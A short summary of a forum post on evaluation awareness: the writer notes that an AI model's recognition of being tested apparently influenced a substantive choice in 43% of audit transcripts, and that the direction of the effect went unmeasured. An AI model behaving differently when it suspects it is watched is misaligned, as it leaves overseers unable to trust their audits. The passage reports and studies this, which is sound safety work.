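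*Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, discusses figures Anthropic published for Claude Mythos 5.2. An investigator reviewed transcripts of an automated audit using tools that read the model's internal activity, and a judge scored the evidence that the model had recognised a test. In 43% of transcripts, this recognition appeared to influence a substantive choice, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. But Anthropic gave little or no indication of whether recognising a test made the model behave better or worse, or by how much. The 43% figure is a reason to trust the audit less, but it doesn't show whether the model would behave worse in real use.
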